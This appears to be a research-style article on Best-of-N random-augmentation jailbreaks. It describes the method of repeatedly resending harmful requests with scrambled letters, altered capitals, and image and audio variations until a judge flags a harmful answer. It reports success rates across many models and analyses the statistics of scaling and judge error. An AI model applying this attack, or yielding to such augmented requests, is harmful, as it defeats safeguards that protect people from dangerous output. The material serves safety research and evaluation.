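# Random-augmentation jailbreaks and whether refusal is a noisy threshold decision

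## Refusal, random augmentation and the question they raise

Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, usually ones whose answers could help someone do harm. A jailbreak is any input that gets a harmful answer from a model despite this training. Unlike some jailbreaks, a random-augmentation jailbreak takes little skill or computation to construct. The attacker sends the same request many times, each time with a different random change to its surface form that preserves its meaning, until the model gives a harmful answer.

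The share of requests that get through keeps growing over thousands of attempts, roughly along a power law. This raises the question of what refusal is. A model that refuses a request 999 times and answers it on the thousandth may be making a close decision under noise. Or it may have a specific refusal mechanism that the thousandth version of the request happened to evade. The growth curve may not be evidence for either explanation.

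### How a model comes to refuse

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. The software running the model turns these scores into probabilities, uses them to draw one token at random, appends it to the text and runs the model again. An answer takes hundreds of these draws, so two answers to the same request can differ, sometimes from the first word.

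A setting called temperature controls how random each draw is. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. Suppose only two openings are plausible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a compliant answer, and the refusal scores higher by 4. The compliant opening then has a probability of about 1.8% at temperature 1, 12% at temperature 2 and 0.03% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software takes the highest-scoring token each time.

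Refusal training changes these probabilities. After the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of ordinary text, it will often continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. For a harmful request, the better answer is a refusal. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) describes the effect as raising the log-odds of safe answers over unsafe ones, meaning the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. The training makes harmful answers improbable but does not bring their probability to exactly zero.

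Current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector, typically a list of thousands of numbers. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The scores for the next token depend on the final state of the stream at the last token, so whatever leads a model to refuse must affect that state.

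A direction in the residual stream is a fixed vector r with the same number of entries as an activation x. If r has length 1, the sum of the products xₖrₖ measures how far x points along r. Researchers can read this number while the model runs. They can also change it, by adding a multiple of r to the stream or subtracting the part of x that lies along r, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

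A circuit is a set of model components that together produce a behaviour. The components include attention heads, which carry information from one token's vector to another's, and the blocks that transform each vector separately. To show that a component belongs to a circuit, researchers disable it and check that the behaviour weakens, or restore it in a damaged run and check that the behaviour returns. A model can have both a direction in the stream that encodes some information and a circuit of components that write and use that information.

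### Best-of-N jailbreaking

The standard version of the attack comes from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024; later published at NeurIPS 2025). For each harmful request, a program applies a random combination of changes and sends the result to the model. Another language model, given grading instructions, then judges the answer. If it finds the answer harmless, the program draws new changes and tries again, up to a fixed limit of N attempts. The method needs no access to the model's internals. The program draws the changes in the same way on every attempt, regardless of earlier failures, which makes the results unusually easy to analyse statistically.

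In text requests, the researchers altered capitals, scrambled letters and added character noise. For models that accept images, they rendered the request as text in a picture and varied its font, size, colour and position. For models that accept speech, they varied the speed, pitch, volume and background sounds of a spoken request. A person could still understand the request in every case.

They tested 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for evaluating models, and checked by hand the answers the judge had flagged. When asked each request once in plain wording, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered one harmfully (0.6%). Within 10,000 attempts per request, its attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests answered harmfully at least once, reached 78%, or about 124 requests. GPT-4o's ASR reached 89%. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from 0% with one plain attempt per request to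 50%, the lowest final figure among the eight text models.

One of the eight models used a defence called circuit breakers, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal representations when it starts to produce harmful output. The ASR was 52% on that model and 94% on a comparable Llama model without the defence.

The jump from 0.6% to 78% is compatible with a model that still refuses nearly every time. If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. When p is one in ten thousand, at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds about 63% of the time. The higher figure also reflects both repeating the request and altering it, and Hughes and colleagues found that repetition alone achieved much less.

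The number of attempts needed for a successful jailbreak varied widely between requests. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ASR was 41% after 100 attempts, so more than half of the eventual successes came in the first 1% of the run. The rest were spread over the remaining 9,900 attempts.

The attack worked less well with images than with text. Within 7,200 attempts, the attack success rate (ASR) for GPT-4o was 56% with images and 87% with text, and the ASR for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 33% with images. With speech, the ASR ranged from 59% to 87% across four models, including 71% for GPT-4o's voice version. Because the attack also works with images and speech, it does not depend on a quirk in how models read misspelled words.

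### Measurements on newer models

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have replaced the commercial ones several times since. Of the models the original researchers tested, the closest to a newer design were OpenAI's o1 family, also from 2024, which write out a chain of reasoning before answering. Hughes and colleagues state in the NeurIPS version that the attack also works on o1. In a comment under the LessWrong post *best of n jailbreaking*, one of them put the attack's success rate after 3,000 attempts at 69.2% for the smaller o1-mini, compared with nearly 90% for GPT-4o-mini.

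The most direct evidence for models from 2025 and 2026 comes from *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which compared many kinds of jailbreak at equal numbers of attempts. The results below are for repeated random augmentation on 100 requests from the JailbreakBench collection.

| Model | ASR within 20 attempts | ASR within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (2025) | 33% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 36% | 74% |
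| GPT-5 (2025) | 7% | not run |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 2% | not run |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 12% | not run |

OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models can be jailbroken about as easily as the models of 2024. Attacks succeeded on 92% and 71% of 200 HarmBench requests within 100 attempts, compared with 54.5% for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o result is close to the 50% that Hughes and colleagues reported at the same number of attempts, which is reassuring given that the two groups used different judges and temperatures.

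The three newer commercial models are clearly harder to jailbreak, but their average ASR still rose with repeated attempts, from 0% after one to 1.7% after five, 4.3% after ten and 7% after twenty. With 100 requests, a difference of a few percentage points between models is only a few requests. The researchers also used a stricter judge for the 20-attempt runs than for the 100-attempt runs, so the table's columns differ in more than the number of attempts.

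Twenty attempts is also five hundred times fewer than were made on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. We don't yet know whether the curves for these newer models keep climbing or level off at some low value, and finding out would test any theory of refusal that predicts one or the other. Some of the refusals may also come from outside the model. When He and colleagues ran a more elaborate attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, between 15% and 40% of calls came back marked as blocked by a content filter, depending on the variant.

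Two other studies from 2026 cover still newer models, though neither repeats random changes thousands of times. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, applied six fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play, to 7,826 harmful requests. Only 0.17% of attempts succeeded on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. Even if every success on Opus 4.8 involved a different request, the disguises would have worked on only about 1% of requests. Targeted attacks, in which a second model rewrote the request in light of earlier refusals, succeeded on 8.5% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 5.0% for Fable 5.

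FAR.AI (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack it ran, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. Frontier models have evidently become better at resisting surface disguises. But trying a fixed disguise once doesn't test whether a model would withstand ten thousand randomly drawn ones, because an attack that rarely works on a single attempt can still succeed when repeated that many times.

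### Three answers

One answer is that refusal is a noisy threshold decision. On this account, a request produces some internal evidence for refusing, and the model refuses when that evidence exceeds a threshold. Random changes to the request and random token sampling shift the outcome from attempt to attempt. The model therefore soon complies with a request whose average evidence is only slightly above the threshold, while a request far above it may need thousands of attempts.

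*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that, with the wording unchanged, 5–12% of prompts flipped between refusal and compliance across random seeds at temperature 0, depending on the model, and 12–24% did at temperature 1. Models consistently refused most prompts, and the flips came from a smaller borderline group. That pattern fits a noisy threshold, although a borderline group could also arise if a detector recognised some kinds of request less reliably than others.

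Interpretability researchers often start from a different view, in which training builds an identifiable direction or circuit that detects harmful requests and causes the model to refuse them. On this view, an attack succeeds when it keeps this mechanism from engaging or cancels its effect, and a random change succeeds when it happens to do either.

If so, strengthening the mechanism should also protect against random augmentation, and there is some evidence that it does. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a defence and tests it against both the removal of refusal features and random augmentation. Under random augmentation, the defence cut the ASR at 7,200 attempts from 98% to 14% on Llama2-7B and from 82% to 12% on Gemma2-2B. Both models are small and old, and three other defences did as well or slightly better on Gemma2-2B, so the result gives only weak support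 to any particular theory of what the defence repaired.

The remaining answer is that the scaling gives no evidence about how refusal works. The ASR curve averages over requests that differ in how likely a single attempt is to succeed, and a suitable spread of those probabilities produces a power law whatever happens inside the model. The exponent then describes the mix of easy and hard requests, so any theory of refusal that allows the same mix predicts the same curve.

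Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk*, derive the scaling from such a spread. Biroli disputes that the exponent is constant, and builds a detailed physical model with a boundary between safe and unsafe answers and random barriers along it. But even in that model, when each altered request gets a single answer, the ASR curve depends only on each request's average chance of success, which the barriers affect.

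The threshold account and the mechanism account can both be true of one model. A direction in the residual stream could carry the evidence, and the components that read it could apply the threshold. The accounts differ on whether a successful random change moves a continuous quantity slightly past the threshold or makes some component fail to detect the request at all. Someone who thinks the scaling is no evidence either way can still accept either account on other grounds, such as measurements and interventions inside the model.

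## What the power law measures

Hughes and colleagues summarised each of their curves with two numbers, a and b:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

The formula uses the natural logarithm. On a plot of log(−log(ASR)) against log N, it is a straight line with slope −b. When the ASR is close to 100%, −log(ASR) almost equals the failure rate, 1 − ASR, so the formula describes a failure rate that falls as a power of N. At lower ASRs, the two differ more. For example, at an ASR of 50%, −log(ASR) is 0.69 and the failure rate is 0.5.

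To fit the line, Hughes and colleagues resampled their recorded attempts to simulate 100 runs of the attack and averaged the ASR over the runs. They dropped the first five points and spaced the remaining values of N evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that the thousands of points at large N would not dominate the fit.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, including Hughes and Price, fitted the same formula to the text results. The exponent b ranged from 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for GPT-4o mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a = 3.44 and b = 0.31, so ten times as many attempts roughly halved −log(ASR). With those constants, the formula gives an ASR of 44% after 100 attempts and 82% after 10,000, a few points above the measured 41% and 78%.

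The formula can also be used to forecast ASR fairly well. Hughes and colleagues used only the first 1,000 attempts to predict the ASR at the end of each run, after seven to ten times as many attempts. The forecasts missed the final ASR by 4.6 percentage points on average (4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for speech). They were good for models with a low final ASR and consistently too low for models with a high one. GPT-4o's data also bent slightly below the straight line, so the attack improved faster than a power law. A few curves flattened at large N, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to their regrading of answers by hand.

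Extrapolating by a factor of ten is only a mild test of a formula, since many smooth curves look alike over that range. The disagreements described below come from longer extrapolations.

### Why a power law is surprising

If a single request succeeds with probability p per attempt, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls exponentially as N grows. With p = 0.01, it is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. If the failure rate instead followed a power law with an exponent of 0.4 and was also 37% after 100 attempts, it would still be about 15% after 1,000.

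The exponential formula assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same success probability p. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the curve for each request separately and found the exponential fall they expected. But their estimator ignores the order of successes, so this check couldn't reveal a success rate that changed during the run. A better reason to accept the assumption is that earlier failures don't influence the program's later changes.

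The program sent attempts in batches of 60 and stopped at a request's first success, so the records give only a rough estimate of p for each request. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect this is why two ways of estimating the exponent agreed less closely for jailbreaks than for other data, but the imprecision doesn't affect the mathematics.

### How averaging produces the power law

The ASR is an average over requests, and requests differ in p. For example, a large set might have 60% of requests with p = 0.1, 24% with p = 0.01, 9.6% with p = 0.001, and so on, with each group ten times harder than the last and 40% as large. After 100 attempts, almost all of the easiest group and most of the next have been answered, and 24% of all requests remain unanswered. After 1,000 attempts 9.5% remain, and after 10,000 attempts 3.8%. Each tenfold increase in attempts leaves about 40% of the unanswered requests,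 so the unanswered fraction follows a power law with an exponent of about 0.4, even though each request's chance of remaining unanswered falls exponentially.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove the general version. Let f(p) be the density of p across requests, meaning that f(p) times a small interval gives the share of requests in that interval. The average failure rate after N attempts is

F(N) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᴺ f(p) dp

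For large N, (1 − p)ᴺ is close to e^(−Np), which is negligible unless p is about 1/N or smaller. Only the shape of f near zero matters, then. Suppose that f(p) ≈ C × p^(b−1) there, for some constant C. Substituting u = Np gives

F(N) ≈ C × N^(−b) × ∫₀^∞ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C × Γ(b) × N^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is just the name for the value of the remaining integral. Since F is small, −log(ASR) = −log(1 − F) ≈ F, and the formula of Hughes and colleagues follows with a = C × Γ(b).

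Conversely, if −log(ASR) falls as N^(−b) for large N, then under mild regularity conditions the density near zero must behave as p^(b−1).

An exponent of 1 corresponds to a density that is flat near p = 0. If the exponent is below 1, the density grows without limit as p approaches zero, so very hard requests are common. All the exponents fitted to text jailbreaks are below 1.

Other distributions of p give other curves. If every request had the same p, the average failure rate would fall exponentially, as it does for each request. If p varied but never dropped below some floor a₀, the decline would also be exponential, because each attempt would eventually multiply the failure rate by at most 1 − a₀.

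Something like this happened with Llama 3 8B, the one model in the text experiments whose ASR rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attack succeeded on every request within the allowed attempts, so there was no tail of extremely hard requests to slow the rise in the average. Hughes and colleagues give a final ASR of 94% for their Llama 8B model after regrading, so the claim of success on every request presumably relies on the automatic judge's verdicts. We can't tell from 159 requests whether p has a true floor for this model or whether the set lacked anything harder.

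The converse theorem also assumes that no nonzero fraction of requests has p = 0. If random changes could never get past refusal for, say, 10% of requests, the ASR would level off at 90%, and a straight line would eventually stop fitting the logarithmic plot.

### The same law without refusal

The derivation does not involve refusal, or even language models. *Large Language Monkeys*, by Brown and colleagues (2024), gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in a set of mathematics problems and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The share of solved problems followed the same formula. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted exponents on 128 problems for seven models from Pythia, a family of small open models built for research. The exponents ranged from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest, which overlaps the range for jailbreaks.

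If the same curve, with similar exponents, appears both when models fail at mathematics problems for lack of ability and when they refuse requests, we can't infer how refusal works from the curve's form.

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a paper on getting more correct answers from a fixed budget, derives the result in a similar way for any distribution of difficulty that behaves as a power law at small p. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) gives a simpler example, a linear model with no threshold for refusing and no circuit for detecting harm. An attempt succeeds when the model's prediction lands within a fixed tolerance of a noisy target. The amount of noise varies between inputs, and inputs with extreme noise have tiny success rates. With a suitable spread of noise levels, those success rates have a power-law tail. Error in the model's predictions adds a separate tail, which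 thins as the model learns.

It is less clear why real sets of requests should have a power-law tail. Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures. One is that benchmark builders aim for a spread of difficulty, with few items that are extremely easy or extremely hard. The other is that researchers are more likely to publish a tidy power law than a messy curve. If the first conjecture is right, part of the exponent reflects the choices of whoever assembled the 159 requests.

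### The Beta model

To turn the theorem into a forecast, one needs a specific distribution of p. Feng and colleagues chose the Beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1 whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). Near zero the second factor is close to 1, so the density has exactly the required shape, and the exponent is α. For large N,

ASR ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

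Feng and colleagues used α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation that tested how many attempts their method needs, and the same values make a convenient worked example. The average p is α / (α + β), or 9.1%. The bracket equals 1.69, and the formula gives:

| Attempts, N | N^(−0.4) | Failure rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.158 | 27% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 11% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 4% | 96% |

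If every request instead had p = 9.1%, only 0.007% of them would survive 100 attempts. The two populations are equally easy to jailbreak on a single attempt, but the number of requests that survive 100 attempts differs by a factor of more than 3,000.

The easy requests drop out early, so those that remain are increasingly the hard ones. In a Beta population, a request that has survived N attempts has an expected p of α / (α + β + N). In the example, this is 9.1% at the start, 0.38% after 100 failures and 0.04% after 1,000. Each request's p stays constant, and the average falls only because the mix of survivors changes, though someone who saw only the totals might conclude that the model was becoming more resistant during the attack.

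To forecast ASR, Feng and colleagues count the successes in a small number of attempts at each request, fit a Beta distribution to the counts, and then reduce the measured failure rate by the fitted power of N. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the ASR after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points across three kinds of attack, two models and two judges. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true p, was off by 12.04 points because it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts can never succeed, when its p might well be one in 500.

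For random augmentation alone, the Beta forecasts were less consistently accurate. On Llama 3.1 8B they missed by about one point with either judge. On GPT-4.1 mini they gave 89.4% where the true figure was 92.6%, and 82.5% where it was 88.6%. The first of these errors is only about three points, but it means the predicted failure rate was 10.6% when the actual rate was 7.4%, an overestimate of more than 40%. Both forecasts underestimated the attack's success, as did those of Hughes and colleagues on the models with high ASRs.

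Feng and colleagues' formula implies that the risk grows slowly with N when α is small, although they write that it grows rapidly. Cutting the failure rate tenfold takes about 320 times as many attempts when α is 0.4, and about 18 times as many when α is 0.8.

A Beta distribution doesn't suit every attack. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied the method to a composed attack, which layers several techniques, and found two clusters of requests that no single Beta distribution can represent. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, while a long tail rarely did. Many never succeeded in 100 attempts, so the fit also needed a lump of requests at p = 0. That lump may be partly an artefact of stopping at 100 attempts, because a hundred failures can't distinguish p = 0 from p = 0.001.

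### An added exponential term

The Beta model and the original fit agree that the exponent settles to a constant. Two groups of results from 2026 challenge this.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, studied repeated sampling with and without targeted attacks, here strings of tokens that an optimiser had designed to suppress refusal. They tested open Llama and OLMo models on collections of harmful requests. Without the added strings, the failure rate fell as a power of N. With them, on weaker models, it fell faster, and a further exponential factor described it better:

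1 − ASR ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

Here ν corresponds to the exponent b, and μ measures the strength of the exponential term. When μ is zero, the formula reduces to a power law. On a GPT-4.5 model, the curve stayed close to a power law even under attack, but on Llama 3.2 3B it differed substantially from one.

The proof generalises the case where p has a floor. It uses the upper limit of 1 − p, the probability of a safe answer, across all requests. If some requests come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, that limit is 1, μ is zero and the curve is a power law. If every request has at least some fixed minimum chance of a harmful answer, the limit is below 1, and eventually each additional attempt succeeds on at least a fixed fraction of the requests that have not yet produced one. On this account, a strong attack raises that minimum for all requests at once.

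Halder and colleagues also offer a physical picture borrowed from the theory of spin glasses, which are disordered magnets. In this picture, possible answers form clusters of high probability, some of which count as unsafe, and an attack shifts probability towards the unsafe clusters. The formula doesn't depend on this picture, because it follows from the distribution of p near its floor, regardless of what causes the floor.

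### A drifting exponent

Biroli rejects both the constant exponent and the exponential term. In this account, E = −log p acts as the height of a barrier. A p of 1% corresponds to E = 4.6, and a p of 0.01% to E = 9.2. Across requests, E follows a normal distribution with mean μ_E and standard deviation σ_E, so p is log-normal.

After N attempts, the requests that have not yet succeeded are roughly those with E above log N, so the failure rate is about the share of the bell curve to the right of log N. As N grows, this boundary moves further into the tail, where the curve falls more and more steeply. The local exponent, meaning the slope of the logarithmic plot at a given N, therefore never becomes constant. For very large N, it grows approximately as (log N − μ_E) / σ_E².

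To test this, Biroli attacked two small open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 400 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. Biroli made 10,000 randomly changed versions of each request and collected one answer to each. The table gives the local exponent for the 7-billion-parameter model under two automatic judges. One of them, Granite, flags many more answers as harmful than the other. The last column gives the local exponent for the Beta example above, where it levels off almost at once.

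| Attempts, N | Measured, Granite judge | Measured, HarmBench judge | Log-normal law, HarmBench judge | Beta example (0.4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

The drift is large and appears with both judges. The exponent would drift for longer under a Beta distribution with a larger β, so a rising exponent at small N is not by itself evidence against the Beta model. But the exponent doesn't level off between 30 and 3,000 attempts, which is harder to reconcile with the model.

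The log-normal law tracks the HarmBench figures closely but fits the Granite judge's figures less well. The constants that Biroli fitted under the Granite judge (μ_E = 4.40 and σ_E = 1.76) imply an exponent of about 1.2 at N = 3,000, well above the measured 0.89. The measured behavior in that case lay somewhere between a fixed exponent and the log-normal drift.

Biroli also compared the laws' forecasts, using data from up to 100 random changes per request to predict the failure rate up to 10,000. The errors below are average differences in the base-10 logarithm of the failure rate, so an error of 0.3 means the forecast is off by a factor of two, and 0.09 means a factor of 1.2.

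| Model and judge | Log-normal | Beta | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, Granite | 0.09 | 0.22 | 1.30 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Granite | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HarmBench | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

The log-normal law did best in every comparison, and the original power law was once wrong by a factor of twenty. The log-normal law's advantage mostly held for requests not used in the fit. When fitted to a random half of the requests and tested on the rest, it had errors of 0.02 to 0.07 under the stricter labels, compared with 0.11 to 0.21 for the Beta law. With the Granite judge on the smaller model, both laws did badly (0.46 and 0.59), because one or two requests determined the end of the curve.

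On a second collection of 200 requests, from HarmBench, the errors with the Granite judge were 0.11 for the log-normal law, 0.19 for the Beta law and 0.78 for the power law. The stricter labels couldn't separate the laws on these requests, because between 86 and 135 of the 200 never succeeded, the failure rate barely changed, and every method predicted it well.

These results make the log-normal law the best available description, but only for a narrow range of cases. The long runs covered two models, both far smaller than any commercial one. They also added random noise to the numerical vectors that represent the input tokens, rather than altering letters and capitals. Biroli tested character edits on the 3-billion-parameter model and found that E still followed a bell curve, but used only 100 edits per request, too few to show how the exponent changes. No one has compared the three laws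 over 10,000 text edits on a frontier model.

### The hardest request in a finite set

If the log-normal law holds, Biroli attributes the exponential term to the finite list of requests in every experiment. The measured failure rate is an average of finitely many exponentials, one per request, and the hardest request's exponential decays most slowly. Once N passes 1/p for that request, the others have nearly vanished, and the average becomes a single exponential. This would happen even if the wider population of possible requests followed a perfect power law.

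With the Granite judge, the hardest of the 400 requests for the 3-billion-parameter model had a p of about 0.9%. The curve should therefore depart from the power law at around 110 attempts, and it did, with the local exponent rising from about 2 to about 100. With the HarmBench judge, the fitted law predicts the break at around 20,000 attempts, beyond the end of the run. On the 7-billion-parameter model, no single request accounted for more than half of the remaining failures up to N = 5,000, so the drift in the first table above isn't the same effect.

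Biroli then repeated the calculation on random subsets of the requests. Each subset followed the general law until its hardest request dominated the result, and larger subsets departed from the law later. If p had a floor, the departure would come at the same point however many requests were added.

This is good evidence about Biroli's data, but it does not settle what Halder and colleagues saw, because they used targeted attacks and Biroli used random noise. Their main contrast, in which the exponential term appears when a strong attack is used on a weak model, fits either explanation. The strong attack may create a true floor, or it may just raise p for the hardest request on the list, so that the list runs out within the budget. Repeating the subset test on data from targeted attacks would distinguish the two.

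The list has only 159 requests, which limits any claim about the tail. In the Beta example, about seven requests would remain unanswered after 10,000 attempts each, so the end of the curve, where the rival laws differ most, would depend on those few requests.

### What the curve alone can reveal

The failure rates after 1, 2, 3 and more attempts are the averages of (1 − p), (1 − p)², (1 − p)³ and so on across requests. Together, these averages determine the distribution of p, and they depend on nothing else. Even a perfect curve, from unlimited requests and attempts, would therefore show only what share of requests has each value of p, not why a request has that value.

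Settling the dispute over the law's form would not change this. Biroli derives the log-normal law from barriers between safe and unsafe answers, but a log-normal p also arises whenever success requires many independent steps to succeed, because the logarithm of a product of many factors tends towards a bell curve. Evading a series of separate detectors would produce a log-normal p, and so would many small shifts in a request's chance of crossing a single threshold, if each multiplied that chance by a random factor.

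The exponent also depends on more than the model. On GPT-4.1 mini, Feng and colleagues found that a trained attack beat random augmentation on the first attempt but was behind it by the fifteenth, so the same model and requests produced curves with different slopes. Biroli varied only the strength of the noise, on one model and 100 fixed requests. From the weakest noise to the strongest, the mean of E fell from 6.8 to 3.2 and its spread from 1.6 to 0.55. A statement such as "this model has an exponent of 0.3" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the attack, the requests and the judge.

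The curve can still rule out some theories. If random changes could never defeat the refusal of certain requests, the ASR would level off below 100%, whereas it would keep rising if noise could overcome any refusal. Only long runs can test this, since even 10,000 straight failures are compatible with a p of up to 0.03%. In Biroli's long runs, with the HarmBench judge, 5 of the 400 requests never succeeded on the smaller model and 25 on the larger one. Those requests might be impossible to jailbreak this way or just very hard.

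Two requests with a p of one in a thousand affect the curve equally. The model might refuse one because the evidence that it is harmful is well above a threshold, and the other because a detector misses only one in a thousand randomly changed versions of it.

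## What counts as a failure of refusal

In every curve so far, p is the chance that a judge calls an answer harmful, whereas theories of refusal are about whether the model refuses. The two usually agree, but when an attack gets 10,000 attempts, even rare disagreements can determine the result.

### Non-refusals, harmful answers and flags

A count of successful jailbreaks may not distinguish between three events: the model does not refuse, its answer is harmful and competent, and the judge flags the answer as harmful.

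A non-refusal can be useless to the attacker. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that translates requests into languages that are scarce in training data. On the small open model Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final answers merely translated the request back into English. Across three models, the attack success rate was 96.0% when the judge looked only for stock refusal phrases, and 2.7% when the judge also rated how specific and convincing the answer was.

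In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) scored answers for harm from 0 to 1 and found three rough clusters: refusals, answers that comply but are incomplete or irrelevant, and harmful answers. The most effective optimised attack they studied moved answers out of the refusal cluster but hardly changed how harmful the answers that weren't refusals were. Refusing and answering well therefore look like separate steps.

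Only non-refusal bears directly on a theory of refusal. The threshold and mechanism accounts both predict when a model refuses, but not whether it knows the answer or can read a scrambled word. Suppose the model fails to refuse with probability q, and a share c of its non-refusals are harmful and competent. If the judge catches a share s of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the chance of a flag on one attempt is

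q × c × s + (1 − q × c) × f

With q = 1%, c = 30%, s = 85% and f = 0.3%, the judge flags 0.55% of attempts. More than half of those flags are wrong, yet the flag rate is only about half the rate at which refusal fails. The share c also varies between requests, so some requests may look hard to jailbreak because the model rarely writes a competent answer to them, as with a hard mathematics problem.

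Random changes can also make a request hard to read. In one published example that Hughes and colleagues counted as a successful jailbreak, Cygnet, a defended model from the company Gray Swan, mistook a scrambled word for the name of a fictional cipher and wrote confused instructions around it. The model didn't refuse, but it may not have recognised the request it was supposed to refuse.

### How judging errors grow with the number of attempts

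If a judge wrongly flags each safe answer with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in N attempts is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ. This is the same formula as for real successes. The table gives the ASR a model would appear to have if it never produced a harmful answer.

| Safe answers wrongly flagged | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
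|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A judge that correctly labels 99.7% of safe answers still gives a perfectly safe model an ASR of 95% at 1,000 attempts.

The table uses the same false-flag rate for every request. If the rate varies between requests, the averaging argument for power laws also applies to the judge's errors, and a suitable spread of rates could produce a power law even if the model never fails to refuse.

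False flags can also inflate small ASRs at small N. The average ASR that He and colleagues found for three recent commercial models rose to 7% within twenty attempts. A false-flag rate of only 0.36% would by itself produce a similar rise. They used a strict judge for those runs, and its error rate may well be lower, so this doesn't explain their result.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) describe the same problem in programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. A model can keep writing solutions until one passes a set of tests, but some wrong solutions pass, and further resampling does not make this less likely. They also found a strong negative correlation between a model's accuracy on a single attempt and its false-positive rate. By analogy, false flags would make up the largest share of recorded jailbreak successes on the hardest requests, where real successes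 are rarest.

Some judging errors are random, because a judge run at a temperature above 0 can give different verdicts on the same answer. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore proposes counting a success only when the judge flags the same answer in all of several calls. This filters out chance verdicts, but a judge that mistakes a restated request for an answer will probably do so every time. Adding more judges has a similar limit, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found several kinds of request on which different judges agreed almost unanimously and were still consistently wrong.

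### What people found when they checked the flags

To guard against false flags from the automatic judge, Hughes and colleagues had their program ignore flagged answers that were very short, repeated the request almost word for word or discussed how to decipher it. They then read every answer that remained flagged. They counted an answer as a success if it gave any information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete, though they report that most successes were comprehensive. Their standard was lenient, but false flags cannot explain the 78% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

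The program stopped working on a request as soon as the judge flagged an answer. If the judge flagged an answer at attempt 400 and a reviewer later overturned the verdict, the request counted as a failed attack at 10,000 attempts, although the program had made only 400. This flattened the ends of some curves, including those of Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. The plateaus therefore don't show that some refusals can withstand any number of random changes, and the final ASRs are probably too low by the reviewers' standard.

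*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse results for automatic judges. Human labellers graded 6,642 answers that one such judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. The answers came from four open models under several attacks, including random augmentation. On a balanced subset, four other judges did little better than chance at separating harmful answers from harmless ones. In one comparison, random augmentation had the highest attack success rate of any attack before correction and the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flags that were right.

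Both findings need qualification. The judges' accuracy would be far higher on all answers, because choosing only flagged ones removes most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. For repeated attempts, though, the flagged answers matter most. Multiplying the ASR by the share of correct flags also lowers it too much when a request has several flagged answers, since only one of those flags has to be correct. The researchers recommend collecting several flags per request instead of stopping at one.

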